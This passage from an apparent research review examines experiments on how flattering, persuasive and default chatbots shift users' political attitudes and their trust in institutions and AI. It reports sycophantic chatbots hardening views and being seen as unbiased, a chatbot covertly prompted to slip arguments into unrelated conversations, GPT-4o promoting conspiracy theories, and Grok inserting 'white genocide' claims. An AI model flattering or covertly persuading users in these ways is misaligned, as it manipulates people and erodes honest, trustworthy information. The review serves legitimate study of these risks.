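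Participants tended to see the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. This casts some doubt on the idea that users expect flattery and discount it. Someone who thinks a chatbot is unbiased has no reason to discount what it says, and might instead discount the disagreeing chatbot too heavily.

### Why the two results differ

The British null result and the American effect conflict less than they appear to, since Luettgau and colleagues have published no number that contradicts the 2.68 points. If we counted Rathje's participants as the British study counted its own, we would miss someone whose view on gun control hardened from 6 to 7. The studies' different outcome measures may explain the whole disagreement.

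The studies would probably still differ in other ways if both teams used the same measure. The British team compared its prompts with a default GPT-4o discussing the same issues, which is a stricter test than comparing them with a conversation about pets. Its participants were also researching an issue, and perhaps often asked factual questions that gave a sycophantic chatbot little to agree with, while the American participants were discussing their own views on gun control.

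The topics differed too. Gun control and abortion divide Americans by party, and many people's opinions on them are part of their identity. Britons may hold their opinions on net zero or prison comfort less firmly. It is hard to say whether this difference would make the effects larger or smaller, because a firmly held view leaves less room for movement but gives a person more reason to welcome support.

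The instructions were similar in spirit, and the British one was if anything blunter. But if one-sided facts cause the effect, it depends on whether GPT-4o selected facts to suit the user, and the British team did not report checking this. The choice of model probably doesn't explain the difference, since both the British trial and the first American experiment used GPT-4o.

Sharma and colleagues' study weakly supports the American result. Its supportive search chatbot moved people slightly further towards their own side than the neutral version did, but the difference just missed statistical significance.

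### Chatbots that argue for the middle

A persuasive prompt can make a population's views more or less extreme, depending on where people start and which stance the chatbot argues for. For example, a chatbot might argue for net zero to two people whose support is measured on a scale with a midpoint of 4. Any increase in support makes Colin, who starts at 6, more extreme, but Ruth, who starts at 2, would have to pass 6 to become more extreme than when she started.

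In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) ran two trials, with 811 and 838 Americans, of chatbots instructed to move people towards the midpoint. In the first, about American support for Ukraine, polarisation fell by roughly 20 percentage points. The effects lasted at least a month. Paid human persuaders and a fixed text did about as well, so the benefit probably came largely from the arguments. But the chatbot did better on some measures of affective polarisation, which is hostility towards people on the other side rather than disagreement with them.

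In *Depolarization Through Conversations With AI*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had chatbots disagree with each participant's most polarised views. The disagreement moderated those views in two experiments with 1,035 people. People's feelings towards their human opponents also improved more when the chatbot listened actively and seemed receptive. A chatbot's manner may affect how people feel about the other side, even if facts have the most influence on their position on the issue.

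Disagreement could also backfire. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from a political stance. People with moderate views seemed more open to persuasion, while some with more extreme views seemed to become more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed. The researchers inferred this from reading the conversations and present it as something for others to test. Hruschka and Appel come close to testing it, since they selected people's most polarised views and still found moderation on average. The views of a minority may still have hardened, but there is little sign that backfiring is the usual response.

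### Whether default chatbots moderate their users

Most people use chatbots that nobody has told to flatter them or argue for moderate positions. *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) quotes John Burn-Murdoch's March 2026 *Financial Times* analysis, "Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite". Burn-Murdoch suggested that ordinary chatbots would draw people away from the most extreme positions and towards moderate views closer to those of experts.

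No people took part in the conversations behind this claim. As James Rosen-Birch explains in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users, giving half of them beliefs based on survey data, and had them discuss politics with leading chatbots. He then calculated where each user would end up:

new opinion = 0.8 × user's first opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's reply

The table applies this formula to Ruth at 2 and Colin at 6, who start 4 points apart.

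| Chatbot | Ruth hears | Colin hears | Ruth ends at | Colin ends at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the same to everyone | 4 | 4 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Leans towards the user | 3 | 5 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Agrees completely | 2 | 6 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

Under the formula, a chatbot can make people more extreme only if it expresses a view more extreme than their own. A chatbot that simply agrees with them does not change their views. Yet in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, agreement backed by one-sided facts seems to have hardened attitudes. The calculation therefore excludes the main danger of flattery by assumption, and it predicts moderation almost entirely because chatbots give fairly central answers.

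The 20% weight is doubtful too. Burn-Murdoch justified it with the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, but they measured the effects of chatbots instructed to persuade. They did not estimate how far people drift towards the views of a default chatbot that only answers their questions.

Some evidence supports the premise that chatbots give centrist answers by default. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes how researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 Swedish political issues and compared the 148,000 texts with the positions of the parties in parliament. Five models usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok differed from them on migration, crime and gender. But a model that writes balanced essays on request may still yield to a user's views in conversation. Bisbee and colleagues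 found that ChatGPT and Grok yielded most to the simulated users with the most extreme politics, the kind of people Burn-Murdoch expects chatbots to moderate.

Rosen-Birch cites such flattery as a reason to reject the idea that chatbots will bring opinions together. The experiments on people don't support going that far. The default chatbot did not make views on gun control significantly more extreme, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's mostly non-political tasks it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Burn-Murdoch may be right, but his simulation is poor evidence. Testing his claim would require a trial that follows real users of default chatbots on divisive issues.

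### Support for violence and other radical positions

The experiments on flattery and persuasion have mostly asked about policies, candidates and conspiracy theories. Very few have asked about radical positions.

Costello and colleagues did so after the assassination of Charlie Kirk, because conspiracy theories about a political murder might plausibly make people more willing to accept violence. On four scales from 0 to 100, they asked:

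- how far violence by the participant's own party was justified in pursuing its goals
- how far it would be justified if the other party won the next presidential election
- whether it was ever acceptable to send threatening messages to the other party's leaders
- whether it was ever acceptable to frighten an ordinary opponent by harassing them online

These questions measure radical positions directly. But the chatbot in that experiment argued against a conspiracy theory, so the results can show whether debunking reduces support for violence, but not whether flattery increases it. The same limit applies to an experiment by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues. They recruited 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to debunk the theory, substantially reduced their belief in it.

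Among experiments with chatbots that agree with their users, *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* comes closest to measuring support for violence. The researchers measured anti-democratic attitudes, as well as positions on issues and feelings about the other party, but a person can hold anti-democratic attitudes without supporting violence.

Other work looks at what chatbots write to extremists. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes a study that graded replies on a scale from rebuttal, through evasion and uncritical validation, to active encouragement. Of 180 replies from Arya, a chatbot from the social network Gab, 162 were higher-risk. One of the subtler dangers was a reply that discouraged violence but did not challenge the conspiracy theory that made violence seem reasonable. Such audits can identify worrying chatbots, but they don't measure whether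 anyone became more radical after reading the replies.

*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) tested persuasion on language models rather than people. Persuasion made the models' stated beliefs more extreme and increased their willingness to go to war. Their support for violent protest fell at first, and rose slightly above that of a control group only after about ten turns. Models may respond quite differently from people, so these results are not evidence of how a person would react. But they suggest that researchers should test longer conversations than the brief ones in most experiments.

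Averages are also a poor way to look for radicalisation. Suppose a flattering chatbot moves one user in a thousand from 0 to 80 on a scale of support for violence and leaves everybody else alone. The average rises by 0.08 points. In a trial with 1,000 people in each of two groups, and a standard deviation of 20, the margin of error on the difference would be

1.96 × 20 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 1.75 points

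which is more than twenty times the effect. The trial would almost certainly find nothing, yet the same chatbot with a hundred million users would have persuaded 100,000 of them that political violence is largely justified.

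## Trust in institutions and trust in the chatbot

People can lose trust in institutions without their political views becoming more extreme. Someone might keep the same opinion of wind farms but stop believing climate scientists.

A prompt could move trust in institutions and trust in the chatbot in opposite directions. If a user asks whether scientists exaggerate global warming, a sycophantic chatbot might say yes. The user could then trust scientists less and the chatbot more, because it seems to admit what scientists won't. A chatbot prompted to defend scientists might raise the user's trust in them but convince the user that the chatbot is biased. The Weidenbaum Center's *Where Americans get and trust political information* suggests that AI tools may give people who distrust the traditional media a way to bypass it. If those people choose a chatbot that confirms their distrust, they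 could come to trust institutions even less and the chatbot more.

Lower trust is not always a bad result. If a politician has lied about prison numbers, someone who learns the real numbers should trust that politician less.

People may also distrust AI in general but trust the chatbot they use. Luettgau and colleagues note that in surveys, most people don't trust AI with medical care or legal advice. But in their survey after the 2024 British election, 87% of those who had used a chatbot for political information thought its replies were accurate, and 62% thought the chatbot was politically neutral.

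### What the British trial measured

Participants in the trials by Luettgau and colleagues rated ten statements about trust on each of the four issues, using the same seven-point scale. Five began "I TRUST" and five "I DISTRUST", and each set covered politicians, the mainstream media, experts, the internet and AI systems. The statistical model compared agreement with the two kinds of statement, so a positive number in the table means more distrust. The units are log-odds, as for political knowledge.

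| What the coefficient measures | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| How much more people agreed with distrust statements than with trust statements | 0.36 | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| How much research widened that gap | −0.08 | −0.17 to 0.009 |
| How much more it widened the gap with a chatbot than with search | 0.026 | −0.08 to 0.14 |

Research seems to have made people slightly more trusting, if it had any effect. The researchers report no difference because the interval just includes zero. But if the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the probability that research increased trust is about 96%.

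The estimated difference in distrust between chatbots and search is close to zero, but its interval extends past the negligible range of ±0.05 at both ends. At the upper end, chatbots would have left people 0.14 more distrustful than search did, which is more than the estimated benefit of research. So the trial did not find that chatbots damage trust, but it could have missed a small effect.

A bigger problem is that these figures combine all five targets, only three of which are institutions. A flattering chatbot could damage trust in institutions without changing the average, as in the hypothetical figures below.

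| Target | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Politicians | −0.3 |
| Mainstream media | −0.3 |
| Experts | −0.3 |
| The internet | 0.0 |
| AI systems | +0.9 |
| Average of all five | 0.0 |

The other two targets, AI and the internet, are also closely tied to the tools in the first trial. If chatbot users came to trust AI more and searchers came to trust the internet more, the two changes could cancel out in the comparison.

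The researchers could also have missed a general loss of trust, because they again subtracted any change on the issues people had not researched. This works well for knowledge, since reading about prisons is unlikely to teach people much about vaccines. But if a chatbot convinced Ruth that politicians lie about everything, her trust in them would fall on all four issues, and the subtraction would remove the effect. To detect it, the team could compare the total change in trust between people who used different chatbots, separately for each target of trust.

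The persuasive prompt raises a further difficulty because on Covid-19 it dealt directly with the government's honesty. GPT-4o had an equal chance of being told to promote either of two opposing sets of opinions. One included the claim that the government was not candid enough about the vaccine's risks, and the other included the claim that the government's messages about those risks were accurate and informative. Any effects on trust in politicians would therefore tend to cancel out across participants.

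The September 2025 version of the paper gives no separate results for the five targets and no trust figures for the prompted chatbots. The UK AI Security Institute mentions the erosion of trust in democracy as a danger in its public summary, but reports results only for knowledge. We therefore can't determine from the published results whether either prompt changed people's trust in politicians, experts or the media.

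### Few other experiments on institutional trust

Few other experiments have measured how chatbots affect institutional trust. Balogh, Greene and Luxton (2026) say that the implications of chatbots for political trust are poorly understood. Govers, Pareek and colleagues (2025), in *Feeds of Distrust*, note that earlier researchers had looked for political bias in language models but not studied how a biased model affects its users' opinions and trust.

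The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about trust in institutions. In one study, after GPT-4o without safeguards argued for one conspiracy theory, participants also believed more in others it had not discussed. Conspiracy theories usually accuse powerful people of plotting in secret, so these participants probably trusted some institutions less afterwards. In a later study, one participant who became almost certain that the government was spraying chemicals from aeroplanes told the chatbot that "we need to stand up to people in power".

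Trust in AI rose during the same conversations that made people more suspicious of others. This is the best sign so far that a prompt can move trust in the chatbot and trust in institutions in opposite directions. But the analysis of other conspiracy theories was exploratory, and the researchers did not ask directly about trust in politicians, experts or the media.

### How persuasion affects trust in AI

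Costello and colleagues asked people before and after the conversation whether they generally trusted AI technologies like ChatGPT. They also asked them to rate the chatbot itself. These are the results from the study without safeguards.

| | Chatbot promoted the theory | Chatbot debunked it |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in trust in AI, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Strength of its arguments, 1 to 5 | 4.11 | 3.84 |
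| Amount of new information, 1 to 10 | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Collaborative rather than adversarial, −2 to 2 | 0.83 | 0.41 |

People trusted AI more after talking to either chatbot, but their trust rose more when the chatbot had argued for the conspiracy theory. They also rated the two chatbots as about equally unbiased, although one had promoted a theory that was probably false.

One reason may be that participants had chosen theories they found partly believable. The promoting chatbot supported their suspicions, while the debunking one had to tell them they might be wrong. A chatbot prompted to persuade can therefore please people much as a sycophantic one does, if the position it argues for happens to suit them.

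The difference in trust was small (0.15 points), and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. The difference with standard GPT-4o was about the same size relative to the spread of people's answers, but it fell just short of statistical significance. In one sentence about all four studies combined, the paper reports an advantage for debunking instead, but this contradicts its abstract and discussion, so it may be a mistake.

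The researchers also measured trust before telling people that the chatbot might have lied, so the results don't show whether people would still trust a company's chatbot after finding out.

Signs of quality that have little to do with accuracy can also affect trust. Even invalid links raise trust in AI search results, and *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found that references and links had a larger effect on people with less education.

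### How flattery affects trust in AI

People tend to mistake agreement for neutrality. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, participants saw only the disagreeing chatbots as biased, and they preferred the flattering ones when they had a choice. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that people were 13% more likely to say they would use a chatbot again for similar questions if it had flattered them.

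Users may therefore switch away from a chatbot that challenges them, rather than noticing and leaving a one-sided one as some people hope.

Trust in AI depends on which political side the chatbot appears to be on, as well as on whether it agrees with the user. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, each chatbot had a political identity. After the conversation, people trusted AI most if the chatbot was from their own side and had agreed with them. They trusted it less if a chatbot from their own side had disagreed, or if one from the other side had agreed. These less trusted combinations were the ones that reduced polarisation, so people may be less willing to use a chatbot that does them some good.

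However, flattery can become too obvious. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) varied agreement and praise separately in an experiment where 224 Americans discussed self-driving cars with GPT-4o. Under different system prompts, GPT-4o was instructed either to find out the user's view and then support only that side, or to keep presenting both sides. It was also instructed to use either warm praise or a neutral, professional tone. All versions of the chatbot drew on the same documents. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a scale from 1 to 7.

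| | Supported the user's view | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the user | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Used a neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the chatbot seem more authentic when its tone was neutral, but less authentic when it also gave praise. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one friendly signal but suspect a motive when several come together. A sycophantic chatbot might therefore gain more trust by agreeing in a neutral tone. The bluntly worded sycophantic prompt in the British trial may have produced the less believable combination of agreement and praise.

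The sample was small, so the evidence for the overall pattern is stronger than the evidence for either comparison alone. For the praising chatbots, the gap of 0.48 divided by its standard error is

0.48 / √(0.21² + 0.19²) ≈ 1.7

which is below the usual threshold of 1.96. The gap for the neutral chatbots is even less certain. The effects on trust are also indirect, because Sun and Wang estimated them by assuming that authenticity affects trust. Praise made the chatbot feel more like a person too, which went with greater trust, so the study doesn't show that praise reduces trust overall.

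Some users notice when a chatbot constantly agrees with them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that when ChatGPT would validate any position, users found its feedback meaningless and did not know which replies to believe.

### What happens when people suspect the chatbot

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether a chatbot is less persuasive when people suspect it is politically biased. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed to remain truthful, then tried to change that belief over three rounds of conversation.

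Beforehand, some people read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards sources that favoured the party they opposed. Others also read about the possible political ties of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party, either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

| Warning | Fall in agreement with the belief, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Reduction in persuasion |
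|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Skewed training data | 0.93 | 23% |
| Skewed training data and Altman's political ties | 0.86 | 28% |

The 95% interval for the stronger warning's effect was 16% to 40%. Both Democrats and Republicans were harder to persuade after a warning about the other party. The stronger warning made people write more and argue back, which suggests they resisted the chatbot's case instead of ignoring it.

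The chatbot argued for the view that most economists hold. Without a warning, 34.4% of people abandoned their original belief, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the stronger warning. The stronger warning therefore made people harder to persuade, but it also left more of them with beliefs that were probably wrong. A political party could exploit this by telling its supporters that an accurate chatbot was biased against them.

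The stronger warning also lowered general trust in AI by 0.10 standard deviations and made people less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. It reduced support for politicians using AI to gather information on policy by 0.24 standard deviations. Distrust of a chatbot might therefore affect how people judge politicians who use one, although DiGiuseppe and Robison did not measure trust in politicians.

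A warning can describe the risks of language models in general, without accusing the chatbot of favouring a party. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, in which GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy and Grok 4.5 discussed 15 other political questions. The chatbots mostly argued against people's existing views. Some participants first read a short warning that language models can make mistakes, can selectively present one side of an issue and "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate".

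Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 60%. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side their chatbot would take, but this had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning.

The two teams' percentages are not directly comparable. The stronger partisan warning reduced the change in belief by 0.34 points on a 0–4 scale, equivalent to 8.5 points on a 0–100 scale. Orchinik and Rand's warnings reduced the change in attitudes by only about 2 points out of 100, but their chatbots had changed attitudes much less to begin with.

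The general warning did less harm to trust in AI, if it did any. Trust fell by an estimated 0.83 points out of 100, with an interval from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, the fall that DiGiuseppe and Robison found would be about 2.5 points, just outside that interval. Perhaps people blame the AI when they read that its training data is biased, but blame whoever wrote the prompt when they learn that someone can prompt a chatbot to manipulate them.

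These results also bear on whether users already correct for a chatbot's slant, as they do in Conlon and Schwardmann's model of flattery. The warning roughly halved the change in attitudes. It should have made little difference if people had already fully expected one-sided arguments, so most people probably start a conversation less suspicious than they should be. Neither team tested a sycophantic prompt, though, and people may be less willing to discount what a chatbot says when it agrees with them.

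Both teams also gave their warnings just before the conversation, whereas someone who reads such a warning when signing up for a chatbot may have forgotten it months later. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that a hidden persuasive prompt left trust in their chatbot platform about the same, although users rated it as more biased.

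## Prompted persuasion in everyday chatbot use

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen political subject with a chatbot. Outside a study, people mostly ask about other things, so a persuasive prompt may have few chances to affect their political beliefs. The chatbot could raise the subject itself, but that is hard to hide. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

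So the effect of a persuasive conversation is not the same as the effect of a persuasive prompt on everybody who uses the chatbot:

average effect on all users = share who have a persuasive conversation × average effect on those who have one

Suppose a company tells its chatbot to favour one side in a referendum. If 5% of users ask about the referendum and each of them moves 10 points towards that side, the average shift across all users is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points. In an experiment that made everyone discuss the referendum, the average shift would be 10 points.

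### Eight weeks with a hidden persuader

Velez and colleagues measured both effects in one experiment. They built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters by email in California, Florida and South Dakota and gave them about four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks, ending in late September 2026:

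- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden prompt to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone with no conditions attached.
- 1,106 people used the default chatbot.
- 632 people used the default chatbot and then, during the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The team chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions on it and it fits into conversations about jobs, money and automation. The hidden prompt instructed the chatbot to add one or two sentences for its side when such a subject came up, at most once per conversation, and otherwise not to mention basic income. For example, a supporter of basic income who asked for help after losing a job might have received practical advice, followed by a remark that such payments would be expensive.

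| | Hidden prompt for eight weeks | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the hidden prompt. Weekly surveys showed no evidence that the hidden prompt's effect grew over time.

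### How often the chatbot found an opening

The chatbot mentioned basic income to 60% of the people in the hidden-prompt group, in about 3.4% of their conversations. They had 65 conversations each on average, so if the mentions had been spread at random,

1 − 0.966⁶⁵ ≈ 90%

of them would have seen at least one. The actual figure was much lower because the mentions were concentrated among some users, presumably those who talked more about money and work.

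After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the group. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. They estimate that reaching 60% without these changes would have taken 11 more weeks.

Most political subjects would have given the chatbot fewer chances to persuade. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on the platform and abortion in 0.04%. At 65 conversations per person, a chatbot that discussed abortion only when a user brought it up would get about one chance for every 40 users.

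But by one automated measure, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 11% of the conversations that offered an opening. The team had instructed it to use restraint, and a second model removed closing paragraphs in which the mention seemed forced. A company less concerned about being discovered could have reached more people with the same conversations.

### Why rarity is only part of the explanation

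If the hidden argument had a smaller average effect only because it came up rarely, people who did hear it would have changed their views as much as those who had the open conversation. To check this, Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by how much the prompt raised the share of people who heard an argument. Among those who answered the final survey, the increase was 51 percentage points. This is less than 60 because the chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income without clearly arguing its side.

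0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

The paper gives 0.068, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.136. That is still only about a fifth of 0.36. The tenfold gap between the two treatments therefore combines a factor of two from rarity and a factor of five from weaker persuasion:

0.36 / 0.034 ≈ (1 / 0.51) × (0.36 / 0.068) ≈ 2 × 5.3

Some of the weakness came from brevity. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words in a conversation with the hidden persuader, compared with 212 in the open one. People who heard the hidden argument at all heard it in about 2.7 conversations on average, or roughly 146 words in total. If every word counted equally, these people should have moved by

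0.36 × 146 / 212 ≈ 0.25

which is well above 0.068, so brevity can't be the only reason.

Timing probably matters too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterward, but people in the hidden-argument group might have read the chatbot's remarks weeks before the final survey. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. Applying that rate to 0.25 gives 0.10, which is inside the interval for the hidden-argument group. This rough calculation suggests that brevity and fading together could account for most of the fivefold difference.

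Results from people who had talked about a relevant subject shortly before the final survey give some support for this. The estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14 among those who had done so in the previous 24 hours and 0.087 among those who had done so in the previous week. But these people were not randomly selected and may have differed in other ways. The team had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the hidden prompt had so little effect. That survey would have shown how much of the open conversation's effect lasted.

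Velez and colleagues also offer weak evidence that hearing the argument more often didn't seem to make a difference. They used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would offer. The third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The evidence is weak because, if each conversation had added the same amount, these groups would have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations, while the margin of error on a comparison between thirds of the sample would be nearly 0.09.

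### A hidden prompt on a subject people were discussing

An earlier test on the same platform shows that a hidden prompt can work when people do discuss its subject. The researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. For half of them, the researchers prompted it to argue that social media benefits mental health and not to volunteer any harms. For the rest, they prompted it to give both sides.

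The one-sided prompt moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and by about nine weeks after the prompts ended it was too small to distinguish from zero.

It also lowered agreement that scientists consider social media harmful by 0.19 standard deviations, and agreement was still about 0.1 lower eight weeks later. This shows that one-sided selection can change what people believe about the state of the science for weeks, though it isn't a clear case of misinformation because researchers disagree about how harmful social media is. Velez and colleagues had not registered an analysis plan for this test, so it deserves less weight than the main experiment.

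### What users noticed

Users of the hidden persuader mostly, but not entirely, missed its prompt. Compared with users of the default chatbot, they rated the platform 0.13 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 higher for bias. The open persuader raised the same ratings by 1.55 and 1.28 standard deviations.

They were also less willing to recommend the platform or keep using it, both by 0.11 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues argue that this limits covert persuasion, because a company that pushed harder would lose more users. The difference was small, about 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and people sent roughly as many messages as those with the default chatbot. However, the researchers paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, so the experiment can't show how many would have left if they had been using the chatbot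 for their own purposes.

### Limits that cut both ways

Several features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would normally be. Many people can still change their minds about basic income, and the payments and suggested topics increased the number of conversations in which it could come up. The participants were also unusual. The team sent 4.97 million invitations, and fewer than one in a thousand people enrolled. Compared with registered voters in general, those who did were more Democratic and more likely to have voted in recent elections.

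Other features of the study probably made persuasion harder. The prompt asked for only a sentence or two, and the team did not train the models to be more persuasive, as a determined company might. Participants had also agreed to a study that might expose them to persuasive information. In other experiments, warnings about manipulation roughly halved the chatbots' effect. The notice in this study was less specific and came weeks earlier, but it may have made some people more careful.

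Even an average effect of one percentage point could decide a close election, although the interval for that estimate ran from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

The most important limit is that users had not asked for the chatbot's opinion on basic income. If someone asks how to vote on a ballot measure, a persuasive chatbot can start trying to persuade them immediately, and they may then read several full-length replies. That exchange would be much more like the open conversation, so the risk also depends on how often people ask such questions.

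### How often people bring up politics

Luettgau and colleagues surveyed a nationally weighted sample of 2,499 adults in the four days after the British general election of July 2024. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had used one for information about politics or current affairs relevant to their vote, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. The paper's abstract gives the period as the week before the election, but its results describe questions about the previous four weeks, so the figures shouldn't be read as use in a single week.

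When people in the same survey listed their sources of political information, a lower share, 9%, included chatbots, compared with 54% for television and 29% for internet search. Of those who had used chatbots for politics, 40% felt some influence on their voting intentions. Most of them said the chatbot had encouraged them to vote, which is different from persuading them to support a party.

Results from American surveys also vary with the question asked. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that in October 8% of US adults were using chatbots to get information about the 2026 election. But in an April poll, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), only about 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics. Both results can be right, since many people who ask a chatbot about a tariff or a court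 case never ask it about an election.

Conversation records don't rely on people's memory. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week in late September, and Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives figures for Election Day in November.

| Share of US conversations on Claude.ai | Late September | Election Day |
|---|---|---|
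| Touched on politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% | about 10% |
| Concerned elections or voting | 0.51% | more than 5% |
| Asked whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | not given |

Conversations about the election became about ten times as common by the day of the vote. The experiment on basic income ended five weeks before the vote, and only 0.7% of conversations on its platform during the eight weeks were about the midterms. A chatbot prompted to persuade people about a candidate would probably have had more opportunities to do so in the last days of the campaign, though some people had already voted by then.

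*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that about half a percent of US conversations in April and May were mainly about politics. Counting every conversation that touched on politics would give a higher share. Only 3% of the mainly political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. The share of political conversations rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May, compared with states that voted later.

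A share of conversations can also make exposure look rarer than it is. If 0.5% of conversations concern an election and somebody has 65 of them, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.995⁶⁵ ≈ 28%

if the subject comes up at random. In practice such conversations cluster among people who are interested in politics, so the share of users who have one is probably smaller.

These numbers allow a rough estimate for a national election. Suppose that the 8% of Americans who used chatbots for election information had all used one prompted to support the same presidential candidate. In the 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, each chatbot moved people by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, so the average across all adults would be

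0.08 × 1.5 = 0.12 points

That is very little, and no company serves all of these people. But the same calculation could give a much larger result for a local contest. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help weighing their options or choosing in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters often know little about these contests, and Lin and colleagues found a far larger effect on a Massachusetts ballot measure than on the presidential race. So the people who ask may be the ones a chatbot can influence most, although Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics to be more engaged than average and harder to persuade.

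NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican but avoids candidates from Donald Trump's movement, and that he has left-wing views on immigration. ChatGPT said it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose. Johnson called ChatGPT "kind of a people pleaser".

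### Whether the same reasoning applies to flattery

A chatbot with a sycophantic prompt can flatter users on any topic, such as a recipe or a job application, so nearly everyone who uses it will experience some flattery. But praise for a recipe is unlikely to harden anyone's view of immigration. The chatbot can directly affect political beliefs only in conversations about politics.

Flattery nevertheless has more openings than persuasion because any political subject will do. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, a persuader interested only in immigration would have found the subject in 0.3% of conversations, or about 0.2 times per person in eight weeks. If people there had talked about politics as often as Claude's users did in September, a sycophant would have had

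65 × 0.0575 ≈ 3.7

political conversations with each person. It could also agree at length, because the user had raised the subject, instead of slipping in a sentence about something else.

In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people preferred flattering chatbots and saw them as unbiased, whereas the hidden persuader made people slightly less willing to continue. A company may therefore have a commercial reason to keep a sycophantic prompt but not a persuasive one.

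Flattery on everyday subjects might also lead people to trust the chatbot more, and so to believe more of what it later tells them about politics. The evidence for this is thin. The hidden argument for or against basic income moved people who already trusted the platform by 0.060 standard deviations and others by 0.021, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

However, a sycophantic chatbot can't swing an election the way a persuasive one can, because it pushes people who disagree with each other, such as Ruth and Colin, in opposite directions.

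### Longer studies of personalised and flattering chatbots

One conversation may not show what months of flattery would do, but the longer studies have mostly been about personal life. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third received no information about them.

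As the days passed, participants felt closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent and useful. They noticed the personalisation, but it made no clear difference to these ratings. At first, it made them less willing to follow the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations, perhaps because they found it presumptuous for a chatbot they had just met to seem to know them.

Akbulut and colleagues attribute the growing closeness to repeated use. But every group used a chatbot, so the study can't separate the effect of using one from the effect of answering the same questions every day. A personalised chatbot is also not necessarily sycophantic, since it can remember that a user dislikes wind farms and still tell her she is wrong about them.

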